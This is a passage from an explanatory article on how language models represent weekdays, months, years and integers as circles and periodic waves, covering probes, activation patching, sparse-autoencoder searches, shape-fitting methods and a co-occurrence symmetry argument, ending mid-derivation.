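# Circular and periodic representations of weekdays, months and numbers in language models

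## Background: hidden states, probes and the geometry of a cycle

A language model turns every word and number it processes into a vector, a long list of coordinates. In several models, the vectors for the seven weekdays lie around a ring in calendar order, as do those for the twelve months. Researchers call these rings circular representations. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found them in two open models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The vectors for integers contain periodic representations, which are waves that rise and fall with a number's last digit or with whether it is even or odd. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in many models. Many researchers had expected something simpler, a single straight direction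 for each concept. The shapes also raise the question of whether a model calculates with them.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or strings of digits from a fixed vocabulary. A program called the tokenizer cuts the text into these units. The model looks up a starting vector for each token, its embedding, and passes the whole sequence through a stack of layers. Every layer adds something to every token's vector. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, write the update for token $i$ at layer $l$ as

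$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + m_i^l .$$

Here $a_i^l$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The term $m_i^l$ comes from the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. The result $h_i^l$ is the token's hidden state, or activation, after layer $l$. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

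Because layers add to the vector instead of replacing it, information from an early layer can persist to the end. Attention also brings in information from earlier tokens. In the prompt "Two days from Monday is", the embedding of "Monday" depends on the word alone, but a few layers later its hidden state may also contain information from "two days from". The model has to predict the answer from the hidden state at "is". A claim about "the vector for Monday" is therefore unclear unless it specifies the token and the layer.

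### The expectation of one direction per concept

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that in their word vectors "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman", as if one arrow marked gender wherever it occurred. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, credit a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues with making the modern form of the idea popular: neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. On this view a hidden state is roughly a weighted sum of arrows,

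$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i ,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly the concept is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the weights to sliders that the model adjusts for each input. Researchers can adjust them as well. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by the company Anthropic, a team found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, and turning it up pushed the model's text towards the bridge.

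Researchers state the linear representation hypothesis in a strong version, which covers all the concepts a network uses, and a weak version, which covers only some. Lee and colleagues list the weekday and month circles among the counterexamples to the strong version. No number of circles could refute the weak version, so they doubt whether it should be called a hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

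A circular representation conflicts with the linear representation hypothesis less than the word "nonlinear" suggests. Engels and colleagues split the hypothesis into two claims, that each representation lies along a one-dimensional line and that the hidden state is a sum of a few such representations. They dispute only the first. A weekday circle lies in a flat plane, and the model can add a vector in that plane to the rest of the hidden state just as it would add a vector along a single line. Linear tools can therefore find a circle if they search for two directions at once.

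### Linear probes and principal components

The commonest of these tools is the linear probe, a linear or logistic regression that a researcher trains to predict some property from hidden states. The researcher runs the model on many prompts, saves the hidden state at a chosen token and layer, and attaches the correct label to each. Fitting the regression

$$\hat{y} = W h + b$$

means choosing $W$ and $b$ so that the predictions $\hat{y}$ come close to the labels. (For predicting a class, a further function turns the output into probabilities.) The model itself stays as it was.

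A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of label. Lee and colleagues describe an example from Nanda and colleagues' 2023 study of a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes on the same model for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99 per cent. The hidden states encoded the board, but the researchers had not at first tried the labels that matched the encoding. A weekday probe can also score poorly if its target is the day's place in a list and the model has stored the day's place on a ring.

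Having so few days also creates the opposite danger. With seven vectors of thousands of coordinates each, a regression can almost always reproduce any seven targets exactly, even shuffled ones. A good fit to the training examples is then meaningless, so the probe must be tested on examples it was not fitted to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also recommend training the same kind of probe on random labels as a control and measuring how much better it does on the real ones.

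Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the vectors along two of these directions gives a two-dimensional view of a space with thousands of dimensions, so points that overlap in the plot may be far apart in the full space. The interesting shape may also lie outside the first two components. For example, the weekday ring of Engels and colleagues appears in the second and third. Anyone who looks through enough pairs of components has some freedom to find the shape they hoped for, which is one reason to want another kind of test.

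### Information that is readable and information the model uses

A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains some information, but later layers may not use it. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) constructed a simple network in which a probe finds information that plays no causal role. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found a similar mismatch in trained vision models that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the vectors at the objects' positions, but changing those vectors no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered little, but changing the vectors flipped the prediction. Engels and colleagues mention that Hanna and colleagues found that a U-shape in GPT-2's representation of the numbers from 0 to 100 was not causal.

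Activation patching is the standard way to test whether a model uses the information in an activation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations. She then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replaces one activation with the saved one, and checks whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". If it does, that activation carries part of the information that distinguishes the two landmarks, and the model uses it.

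Arithmetic allows a more precise prediction. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and suppose that it first computes $x + y$ at some location. One can test this by running the network on 1, 2 and 3 but replacing the vector at that location with the one from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the supposition is right, the network should output $4 + 5 + 3 = 12$, instead of the 6 or 15 that the unmodified runs would produce. If the outputs match such predictions for all pairs of inputs, that is strong evidence that the location holds the partial sum and that the network uses it.

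Barez and colleagues describe how a researcher can patch only the part of a hidden state that lies in the directions a probe has found. This is the test that matters for circles, since a whole hidden state contains much information besides the day of the week.

The direction of the swap determines what it tests. Copying an activation from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the right answer, while the reverse swap tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results. If either of two components can produce the right answer on its own, corrupting one changes nothing, so a necessity test will miss both. These results hold only for the kinds of prompt tested.

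### Why seven days need a circle

Arithmetic modulo $m$ keeps only the remainder after division by $m$. If the days are numbered from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, five days after Thursday is $3 + 5 = 8$, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7, so the day is Tuesday. The numbers 1, 8, 15 and 22 all leave remainder 1, so they belong to the same residue class.

A model cannot place the seven days at separate points on a straight line and keep every day equally far from the next. If Monday is at 0 and Tuesday is at 1, Wednesday must be at 2, because it has to be one unit from Tuesday and Monday already occupies 0. Each later day likewise has only one free position, which puts Thursday at 3 and Sunday at 6. Sunday is then six times as far from Monday as Tuesday is, even though both days are next to Monday in the week.

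One more dimension solves the problem. Give day $k$ the coordinates

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right), \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, 6.$$

| Day | k | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 2 | 102.9° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 3 | 154.3° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 4 | 205.7° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
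| Saturday | 5 | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 6 | 308.6° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

When the seven weekdays are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours are $360/7 \approx 51.4$ degrees apart, including Sunday and Monday. On a circle of radius 1, the straight-line distance is 0.87 between neighbours, 1.56 between days two steps apart and 1.95 between days three steps apart, whichever day one starts from. Moving forward by a given number of days is a rotation through a fixed angle. The same holds for the twelve months, with steps of 30 degrees.

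Neither coordinate alone determines the angle. Tuesday and Sunday, for example, have the same cosine, 0.62, and differ only in their sine. A circular probe is therefore a pair of linear probes, one trained to output the cosine and the other the sine, from which the researcher recovers the angle. A linear magnitude probe is trained to predict a single number, the day's position from 0 to 6, so it fits a straight line with Monday and Sunday at opposite ends.

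### Waves over the integers

The last digit of a number, its remainder modulo 10, runs from 0 to 9 and starts again as we count upwards, although the integers themselves do not form a cycle. The coordinates $(\cos 2\pi n/10,\ \sin 2\pi n/10)$ put 7, 17 and 27 at the same point of a circle with ten positions. A Fourier component is the part of a representation that varies as a sine and cosine of one period $T$. For $T = 2$, the sine is zero at every integer and the cosine is $+1$ for even numbers and $-1$ for odd ones. A number's vector can contain several such components at once. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe it as a "generalized helix", a line for size plus circles of several periods.

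To find out which periods are present, researchers take a Fourier transform over the integers. Let $e(n)$ be the model's vector for the integer $n$, with $n$ running from 0 to $N-1$. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, measure the power at each period $T$, which in ordinary cosines and sines comes to

$$P(T) = \frac{1}{N}\left( \Bigl\lVert \sum_{n} \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{T}\; e(n) \Bigr\rVert^2 + \Bigl\lVert \sum_{n} \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{T}\; e(n) \Bigr\rVert^2 \right).$$

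The available periods are $T = N/k$, for whole numbers $k$ from 1 to $N/2$. The formula multiplies each number's vector by the height of a cosine wave at that number and adds up the products, then does the same with a sine wave. The products accumulate where the vectors rise and fall in step with the wave, and cancel otherwise. The power, computed from the squared lengths of the two sums, measures how much of the variation across the integers has the wave's period. A Fourier peak is a period with much more power than its neighbours.

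For example, suppose each vector has a single coordinate, $+1$ for even numbers and $-1$ for odd ones, with $N = 1000$. At period 2, all 1000 products with the cosine are $+1$, all the products with the sine are 0, and the power is 1000. At every other available period, both sums of products are exactly zero. By contrast, a coordinate that simply grows with the number never repeats within the range, and most of its power, leaving aside its average, falls on the longest periods.

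The range of integers affects how sharp the peaks are. A wave whose period $T$ divides the range $N$ gives one sharp peak, because it fits into the range a whole number of times. Otherwise, its power spreads over neighbouring periods. Zhou and colleagues use a range of 520, so their $k$th wave has period $520/k$. The 52nd, for example, has period 10, and the 260th has period 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark stopped at 360, one short of their limit, because 360 has more divisors.

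### Which numbers have a vector of their own

The transform needs one vector per integer, and whether a model has one depends on its tokenizer. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model, has a single token for each integer from 0 to 361. Pythia-6.9B has one for each integer from 0 to 557, and Llama 3.1 8B has one for each from 0 to 999. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest open models also have a token for every number of up to three digits.

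Other tokenizers split numbers into digits. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, list PaLM, the first two Llama generations and Mistral in this group. According to *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), the number 100 takes three tokens in Gemma and Qwen, and four in Mistral and Phi because they add a token for the leading space. Such models have separate embeddings for 3, 4 and 7 but none for 347. A researcher can still examine the hidden state at the last digit, after attention has brought in the earlier ones, but the result depends on how far the model has assembled the number by then.

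Tokenization also affects the arithmetic itself. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) points out that a model with multi-digit tokens must compute the whole answer to $347 + 231$ in one pass through its layers, whereas Gemma 2 needs only the next digit and can leave the rest to later passes. A mechanism found in one kind of model may therefore be absent from the other. Tokenization also helps to explain why the evidence on weekdays and integers comes from partly different models. Mistral 7B, where Engels and colleagues found weekday and month circles, has no single-token vectors for 10, 11 or 12 to transform, while the Llama 3 family can be used for both kinds of study.

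## Weekdays and months on a circle: when two dimensions form one feature

Plotting two quantities against each other does not make them a single feature. The cosine and sine of a weekday's angle, for example, might be two separate features. Engels and colleagues proposed a way to distinguish a single two-dimensional feature from two separate ones, then searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension.

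### Reducible and irreducible features

They define a feature as a function $f$ that assigns a vector of $d_f$ coordinates to each input in some set. The feature is active only on those inputs. For instance, a function that gives each integer token its value is a one-dimensional feature that is active only on integers. Some inputs are more common in text than others, so some values of $f$ occur more often. The definition concerns this probability distribution, $p$, over the feature's values.

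A feature is reducible if some rotation $R$ and shift $c$ split its coordinates into two parts,

$$R f + c = \begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix},$$

that meet at least one of two conditions. The feature is separable if the parts are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. It is a mixture if some inputs vary only in $a$ while $b$ stays at zero:

$$p(a,b) = w\,p(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p(a,b), \qquad 0 < w < 1.$$

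Here $\delta(b)$ is a distribution concentrated entirely at $b = 0$, and $w$ is the share of inputs it covers. The $p(a,b)$ on the right describes only the remaining inputs, which must not overlap with the others. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift satisfies either condition. The definition has to consider every rotation because two independent quantities can look dependent when they don't line up with the coordinate axes.

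Real data rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues turn them into two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the parts over all ways of splitting them:

$$S(f) = \min I(a;b).$$

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much uncertainty about one part disappears when the other is known. An index of zero means that the feature separates completely. The mixture index is

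$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\ \mathbb{P}\left( |v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[(v \cdot f + c)^2\right]} \right).$$

In a plane, $v$ and $c$ define a straight line, and the mixture index is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around any such line. The band's edges lie at $\epsilon$ times the points' typical distance from the line, and the researchers set $\epsilon$ to 0.1. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. For a cloud of points in a plane, the researchers estimate the separability index by trying 1,000 rotation angles and the mixture index by using gradient descent to find the band that holds the most points.

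### Latitude, dog breeds and weekdays

Latitude and longitude are the researchers' example of a separable feature. If the two were independent and each followed a bell curve, the separability index would be 0 and the fullest band would hold only about 8 per cent of the points, so the feature would count as separable but not as a mixture. Real places meet these assumptions only roughly. For example, a town at 50 degrees south is almost certainly in Patagonia, so its latitude greatly narrows the range of likely longitudes.

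Their example of a mixture is a dog's breed, stored with one axis per breed. If there are ten equally common breeds, a poodle has a 1 on the poodle axis and a 0 on the other nine. Nine tenths of dogs have a 0 on the poodle axis, so the mixture index is 90 per cent. The ten coordinates are separate yes-or-no features that never occur together.

If seven equally common weekdays are evenly spaced on a perfect circle, no straight line passes through more than two of them, and the fullest band holds two sevenths of the points, or 29 per cent. No rotation makes the two coordinates independent, because knowing one always narrows down the day. Even at the most favourable rotation, they share 1.95 bits of information, out of the 2.81 bits needed to identify one day in seven.

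The scores have two weaknesses in this case. Taken literally, the definition counts seven exact points as a mixture, because a line through Monday and Tuesday contains two sevenths of the inputs and none of the other days. Engels and colleagues note that points spread continuously along the ring would lower the mixture index, but *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) presents evidence that the regions between the seven weekdays have no intermediate meaning. The scores also don't depend on which day each point represents. Swapping Tuesday and Friday would change neither score, so somebody still has to check that the days are in calendar order.

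### Searching with a sparse autoencoder

A researcher who already suspects a weekday ring can collect weekday tokens and plot them. Finding unsuspected shapes is harder, because each hidden state is a sum of many features. Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to take the sum apart. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few directions at a time. It converts a hidden state $x$ into a list of strengths $z$ and then into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

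$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(E x), \qquad \hat{x} = D z.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of $D$ are the dictionary elements. Training reduces the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ plus a penalty that grows with the number of non-zero strengths.

It may seem odd to look for circles with a tool that produces single directions. The researchers argue that the penalty makes the circle visible. An autoencoder could describe a ring with two elements, but it would then need both of them at nearly every point. Many elements spread around the ring, each active only on a nearby stretch, incur a smaller penalty. Neighbouring elements then point in similar directions, so they have a high cosine similarity. (This is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.)

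In tests on artificial data, an autoencoder with two elements used both for every point on a circle, while one with ten spread them around the circle and used a few for each point. The researchers then placed two circles in separate planes of a ten-dimensional space and trained an autoencoder with 64 elements. Clustering the active elements by direction recovered exactly the two planes.

The search in a language model has four steps:

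1. Train the autoencoder. For GPT-2 the researchers used autoencoders that Joseph Bloom had already trained, with about 25,000 elements at layer 7. For Mistral 7B they trained their own on more than a billion tokens, with 65,536 elements at each of layers 8, 16 and 24.
2. Cluster the dictionary elements by cosine similarity. In GPT-2 they used a standard method, spectral clustering, to form 1,000 clusters. Mistral's dictionary was too large for that, so they linked each element to its two nearest neighbours, cut every link with a similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters at layer 8.
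3. Rebuild the hidden states from one cluster alone. They ran hidden states through the autoencoder, set the strengths of all elements outside the cluster to zero, and discarded any state that activated nothing inside it.
4. Inspect and score the result. They plotted the rebuilt vectors along pairs of principal components and computed the two indices on the same planes.

The clusters depend on the cut-off, which was 0.5. A much lower value merges all the elements into one cluster, and a much higher value leaves each element by itself, but the weekday cluster appeared over a fairly wide range in between. If each weekday had one element on an evenly spaced ring, neighbouring elements would have a similarity of 0.62, while those two days apart would have $-0.22$. The links between neighbours would be enough to connect all seven elements into one cluster.

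### What the search found

In layer 7 of GPT-2, the search found weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a ring. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, it found rings for weekdays and months. These orders are very unlikely to be due to chance. Seven points placed randomly around a ring have a 1 in 360 chance of falling in calendar order, clockwise or counterclockwise. For twelve points, the chance is about 1 in 20 million. Mistral's rings also include words that are neither weekdays nor months. "Weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" lies between December and January.

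The researchers had picked out the GPT-2 rings by eye, and these clusters mostly ranked high on the indices too. When they multiplied each cluster's separability index by one minus its mixture index, weekdays ranked 9th of the 1,000 clusters, years 15th and months 28th. When they combined the two scores another way, weekdays ranked 8th and years 12th, but months fell to 105th. The scores can therefore narrow a search for circles, but not every high-ranking cluster is one. Other clusters near the top include one for "such" and one for "B", whose points group to some extent by the next token.

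The rings usually appear in the second and third principal components because the first reflects intensity, or how strongly the feature is active. The ring's radius grows with intensity, so the researchers suggest picturing the whole shape as a cone. Weekday tokens lie further from the tip the more strongly the feature is active, and their angle around the axis gives the day.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, separate a feature's intensity from its value. They write each feature's contribution to the hidden state as $\rho_f(x)\,v_f(x)$, where $\rho_f(x)$ is the intensity and $v_f(x)$ is a vector of length one that represents the value, such as Monday or March. When they scaled the weekday and month vectors from Mistral 7B to length one and plotted three components instead of two, the rings bent up and down along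 the third. The earlier plots show a flat circle because they leave that component out. Two dimensions are enough to identify the day, but the feature occupies at least three.

The search found little else. Engels and colleagues inspected roughly 500 clusters in GPT-2 and 2,000 in Mistral 7B by hand, and say they do not know why so few interpretable shapes emerged. They may have failed to recognise some of the high-scoring ones, most such features may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or there may not be many to find. Until someone rules out the first three explanations, we cannot infer much from the five rings about how common multi-dimensional features are.

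### Years do not come round again

Unlike weekdays and months, the years from 1900 to 1999 do not form a cycle, so their ring in GPT-2 is puzzling. A third dimension also helps to explain this case. Modell and colleagues found that the year vectors form a curve that bends through all three components. To check their order, they linked each vector to its ten nearest neighbours and measured how far every year lay from 1900 along these links. The ranking by distance matched the calendar order with a Spearman rank correlation above 0.99. On a closed ring, the distances would have risen until the middle of the century and then fallen, giving a correlation near zero, so the years form a bent line with two separate ends.

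An open curve can still be irreducible, because the definition requires only that the coordinates depend on each other and do not split into parts that never occur together. The 15th place for years is therefore consistent with an open curve.

The years are also unevenly spaced along it. Modell and colleagues found that the distances correlate at 0.99 with $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, a much better fit than the year itself. They chose 2019 because OpenAI released GPT-2 that year. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The dates from 1 January to 31 December, by contrast, form a closed loop in text-embedding-large-3, an OpenAI model that turns whole texts into vectors. Distances along this loop correlate at 0.97 with distances around the calendar.

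Modell and colleagues point out that later layers can compute more with linear operations if the model represents years along a curve instead of a straight line. From a straight line, a linear readout can recover only the year $z$, rescaled or shifted. If the vector also has coordinates proportional to $z^2$ and $z^3$, a linear readout can produce any cubic function of the year, including one that is high in mid-century and low at both ends. They argue only that the curve would be useful, and their experiments do not test whether GPT-2 uses it this way.

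A straight direction for time can exist alongside the curve. In *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream*, Leask, Bussmann and Nanda describe one that orders events, people and concepts by historical period. It does not coincide with any principal component of the dictionary elements they studied, so a search that looked only at principal components could have missed it.

### The dispute over "linear"

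An earlier version of the paper by Engels and colleagues prompted a discussion about whether a circle, which is curved but lies in a flat plane, is a non-linear feature. They now describe it as both linear and non-linear. In their view, the circle is linear because it lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, which is the set of all weighted sums of a few fixed directions. It is non-linear only because that subspace has more than one dimension, which is why their title includes the phrase "One-Dimensionally Linear". The bending that Modell and colleagues saw is consistent with this, since a ring that takes up three dimensions still lies in a small linear subspace.

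Chris Olah of Anthropic addressed the same question in a note for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal posts that the company asks readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting. His terms caused some confusion. *One-dimensional vs multi-dimensional features*, a post about the note, explains that "one-dimensional" refers to the structure of a feature, not the length of the activation vector, which has 768 coordinates in the small version of GPT-2.

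The circles refute the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis only if it covers every feature. Lewis Smith, in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, states it more cautiously, as covering all features "or the vast majority", and five circles among tens of thousands of dictionary elements cannot refute that. Smith adds that finding many one-dimensional features also does not show that nearly all features are one-dimensional.

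It is also always possible to write a circle as a sum of one-dimensional pieces, with the cosine along one direction and the sine along another. Engels and colleagues acknowledge this. Their alternative hypothesis is that a hidden state is a sum

$$x = \sum_i V_i f_i$$

of low-dimensional irreducible features $f_i$, each of which a matrix $V_i$ places in its own subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others. This is stricter than the one-dimensional version, because it does not allow the cosine and the sine to count as two features. They also prove that the number of subspaces that fit into a hidden state can still grow exponentially with its length, although the number they can guarantee falls steeply as the subspaces gain dimensions.

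*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) defends the one-dimensional pieces as the basic units, which should be enough to rebuild any curved shape. The paper selects a group of related autoencoder features, such as twelve for the months, and keeps only their strengths on each input, ignoring the directions they point in. The principal components of these strengths show geometric structure. The months can form a ring only if the features of neighbouring months are active together to some degree. If each month activated only its own feature, and all to the same extent, the twelve months would be equally far apart and have no order.

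Both accounts are therefore compatible with the same plots. They differ over whether the ring or its pieces should count as the unit, and statistics of hidden states alone may not be enough to decide. Engels and colleagues list their purely statistical definition as a limitation. Evidence that the model calculates with the ring would be a stronger reason to treat it as a unit, and they tested for this separately by moving hidden states around the weekday circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

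### Grouping features that fire together

A sparse autoencoder splits a ring across several elements, which someone then has to group together. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how autoencoders divide a curved shape, or manifold, among their elements. They trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. In the ideal case, which they call capture, a few elements span the shape's subspace and the same few are active at every point. At the opposite extreme, which they call shattering, each element covers its own stretch of the shape and hardly overlaps with the rest.

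The trained autoencoders ended up in between. The researchers added elements one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variation, and the reconstruction kept improving well after there were more elements than the shape had dimensions. They call this dilution, meaning that many partly redundant elements jointly represent the shape. On the weekday ring, different elements responded to different days. Although years do not repeat, their representation had a repeating part, with some elements becoming active every ten years according to the last digit. Other elements carried information about the decade.

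Bhalla and colleagues also question the use of cosine similarity for clustering. Elements that cover distant parts of a shape need not point in similar directions, although they belong to the same shape. For colours, weekdays and temperature, the researchers took the top three elements each and compared five measures of similarity. Cosine similarity failed to separate the three groups. The clearest results came from two measures of which elements are active together, one of them based on the Ising model from physics:

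$$p(s) \propto \exp\Bigl( \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i \Bigr).$$

Here $s_i$ is $+1$ if element $i$ is active and $-1$ otherwise, and $h_i$ accounts for how often the element is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two elements tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Both tendencies suggest that the elements belong to one shape, and exclusion counts because a token that means Monday rarely also means Thursday.

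The comparison disadvantages cosine similarity, because three weekday elements may lie far apart on the ring with no other elements between them to link them. Engels and colleagues could rely on chains of neighbours and recovered the weekdays in two models, but such chains break if the dictionary has gaps. Grouping by couplings recovered colours, temperature and political bias in Llama 3.1 8B without labels. It also found a shape nobody had been looking for, which reflects how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless regard such grouping as a workaround until there are autoencoders that treat whole shapes as their basic units.

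### Testing a named shape

Researchers who have labels can take a more direct route. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, start from a guess about the shape and measure how well it fits. They gave models short texts about three people, each with a date, and asked a question such as who took a bus first. Each date received a label $y$ between 0 for 1 January and 1 for 31 December. A circle implies the following distance between two dates:

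$$d(y_i, y_j) = 2 \sin\bigl(\pi \min(\delta,\, 1 - \delta)\bigr), \qquad \delta = |y_i - y_j|.$$

The distance is 0 between the first and last days of the year and 2 between dates half a year apart. For a straight line, the distance is simply $\delta$, which puts the first and last days furthest apart. The method then looks for a linear map $W$, here to three dimensions, that makes the distances between hidden states match the proposed ones as closely as possible:

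$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i<j} \Bigl( \lVert W(x_i - x_j) \rVert^2 - d(y_i, y_j)^2 \Bigr)^2.$$

Stress is the mismatch that remains on examples outside the training set, relative to the size of the proposed distances. Repeating the procedure with lines, semicircles, clusters and other shapes shows which has the lowest stress. This overcomes a weakness of judging plots by eye, but the method can only compare shapes that someone has thought of. Different shapes often had similar stress, and the researchers needed repeated resampling to separate them. Random labels gave much higher stress, so the method does not find a good fit in all data.

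Dates fitted a circle best in instruction-tuned models of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. In the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, they best fitted a variant based on counting steps around the circle. Tiblias and colleagues added random noise to the hidden states of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B. Noise in the subspace they had found reduced accuracy even when that subspace had only two dimensions, whereas the same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This is evidence that the model's answers depend on the subspace, but the noise test cannot show that they depend on the circular arrangement within it.

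The shape also depended on the question. At the last token before the answer, the same dates formed a circle when the question was who came first and separate clusters when the question was who was born in spring.

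## Why cyclic words form circles: symmetry in word co-occurrence

Writers mention January alongside February more often than alongside August. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace the circular arrangement of months in language models to regularities of this kind. They prove that a simple model trained on how often pairs of months appear together will place the months on a circle if those frequencies depend only on how many months apart the two are. This holds even if nothing in the training involves calendar arithmetic.

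### What a word embedding model learns

The proof concerns word embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word the same vector in every sentence and have no stack of layers. Training pulls together the vectors of words that often occur near each other and pushes other vectors apart. The vectors are learned only from how often each pair of words occurs together.

Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of $i$ and $j$, and let $P_i$ be the overall frequency of word $i$. If two words had nothing to do with each other, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_i P_j$. Karkada and colleagues measure the departure from this with

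$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)} .$$

The value is 0 if two words occur together as often as expected by chance, positive if more often, and $-2$ if never.

The shape of the embedding follows from the eigenvectors of this matrix. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word. Multiplying it by the matrix only scales it by a constant, called its eigenvalue. Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that each leading eigenvector gives every word one coordinate, equal to the word's entry in the eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue's absolute value. A model with $d$ dimensions keeps roughly the $d$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

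### Four seasons on a square

Suppose each season has a co-occurrence of 3 with itself, 2 with either neighbour and 1 with the opposite season. (Real values of $M^\star$ cannot exceed 2, but rescaling the whole table changes only the size of the resulting shape.) In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 & 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 3 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 & 3 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 & 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

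Each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. Such a matrix is called circulant. Multiplying it by $(1,1,1,1)$ gives $(8,8,8,8)$, so the eigenvalue is 8. Multiplying it by $(1,0,-1,0)$ gives $(2,0,-2,0)$, so the eigenvalue is 2, as it is for $(0,1,0,-1)$. The last eigenvector, $(1,-1,1,-1)$, has eigenvalue 0.

Scaling each eigenvector to length 1 and multiplying by the square root of its eigenvalue produces the coordinates:

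| Season | Eigenvalue 8 | Eigenvalue 2 | Eigenvalue 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1.41 | 1 | 0 |
| Spring | 1.41 | 0 | 1 |
| Summer | 1.41 | −1 | 0 |
| Autumn | 1.41 | 0 | −1 |

All four seasons have the same first coordinate, which PCA removes by subtracting the average vector. The other two coordinates put the seasons at the corners of a square, in calendar order. The dot products of the full three-coordinate vectors reproduce the original table. For example, the dot product for winter and spring is $2 + 0 + 0 = 2$.

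Symmetry alone does not guarantee the calendar order, which also depends on co-occurrence falling with distance. If each season had a co-occurrence of 3 with itself, 2 with the opposite season and 1 with each neighbour, the matrix would still be circulant and have the same eigenvectors. But the two eigenvectors that place the seasons on a square would have an eigenvalue of 1, while $(1,-1,1,-1)$ would have 3. The leading coordinate would then put winter and summer at one point and spring and autumn at another.

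### Twelve months and the bend in the ring

The same calculation works for any number $n$ of words in a cycle. Let $c(d)$ be the co-occurrence of two words $d$ steps apart, and multiply the matrix by a cosine wave that completes $k$ periods per cycle. The entry for word $a$ is

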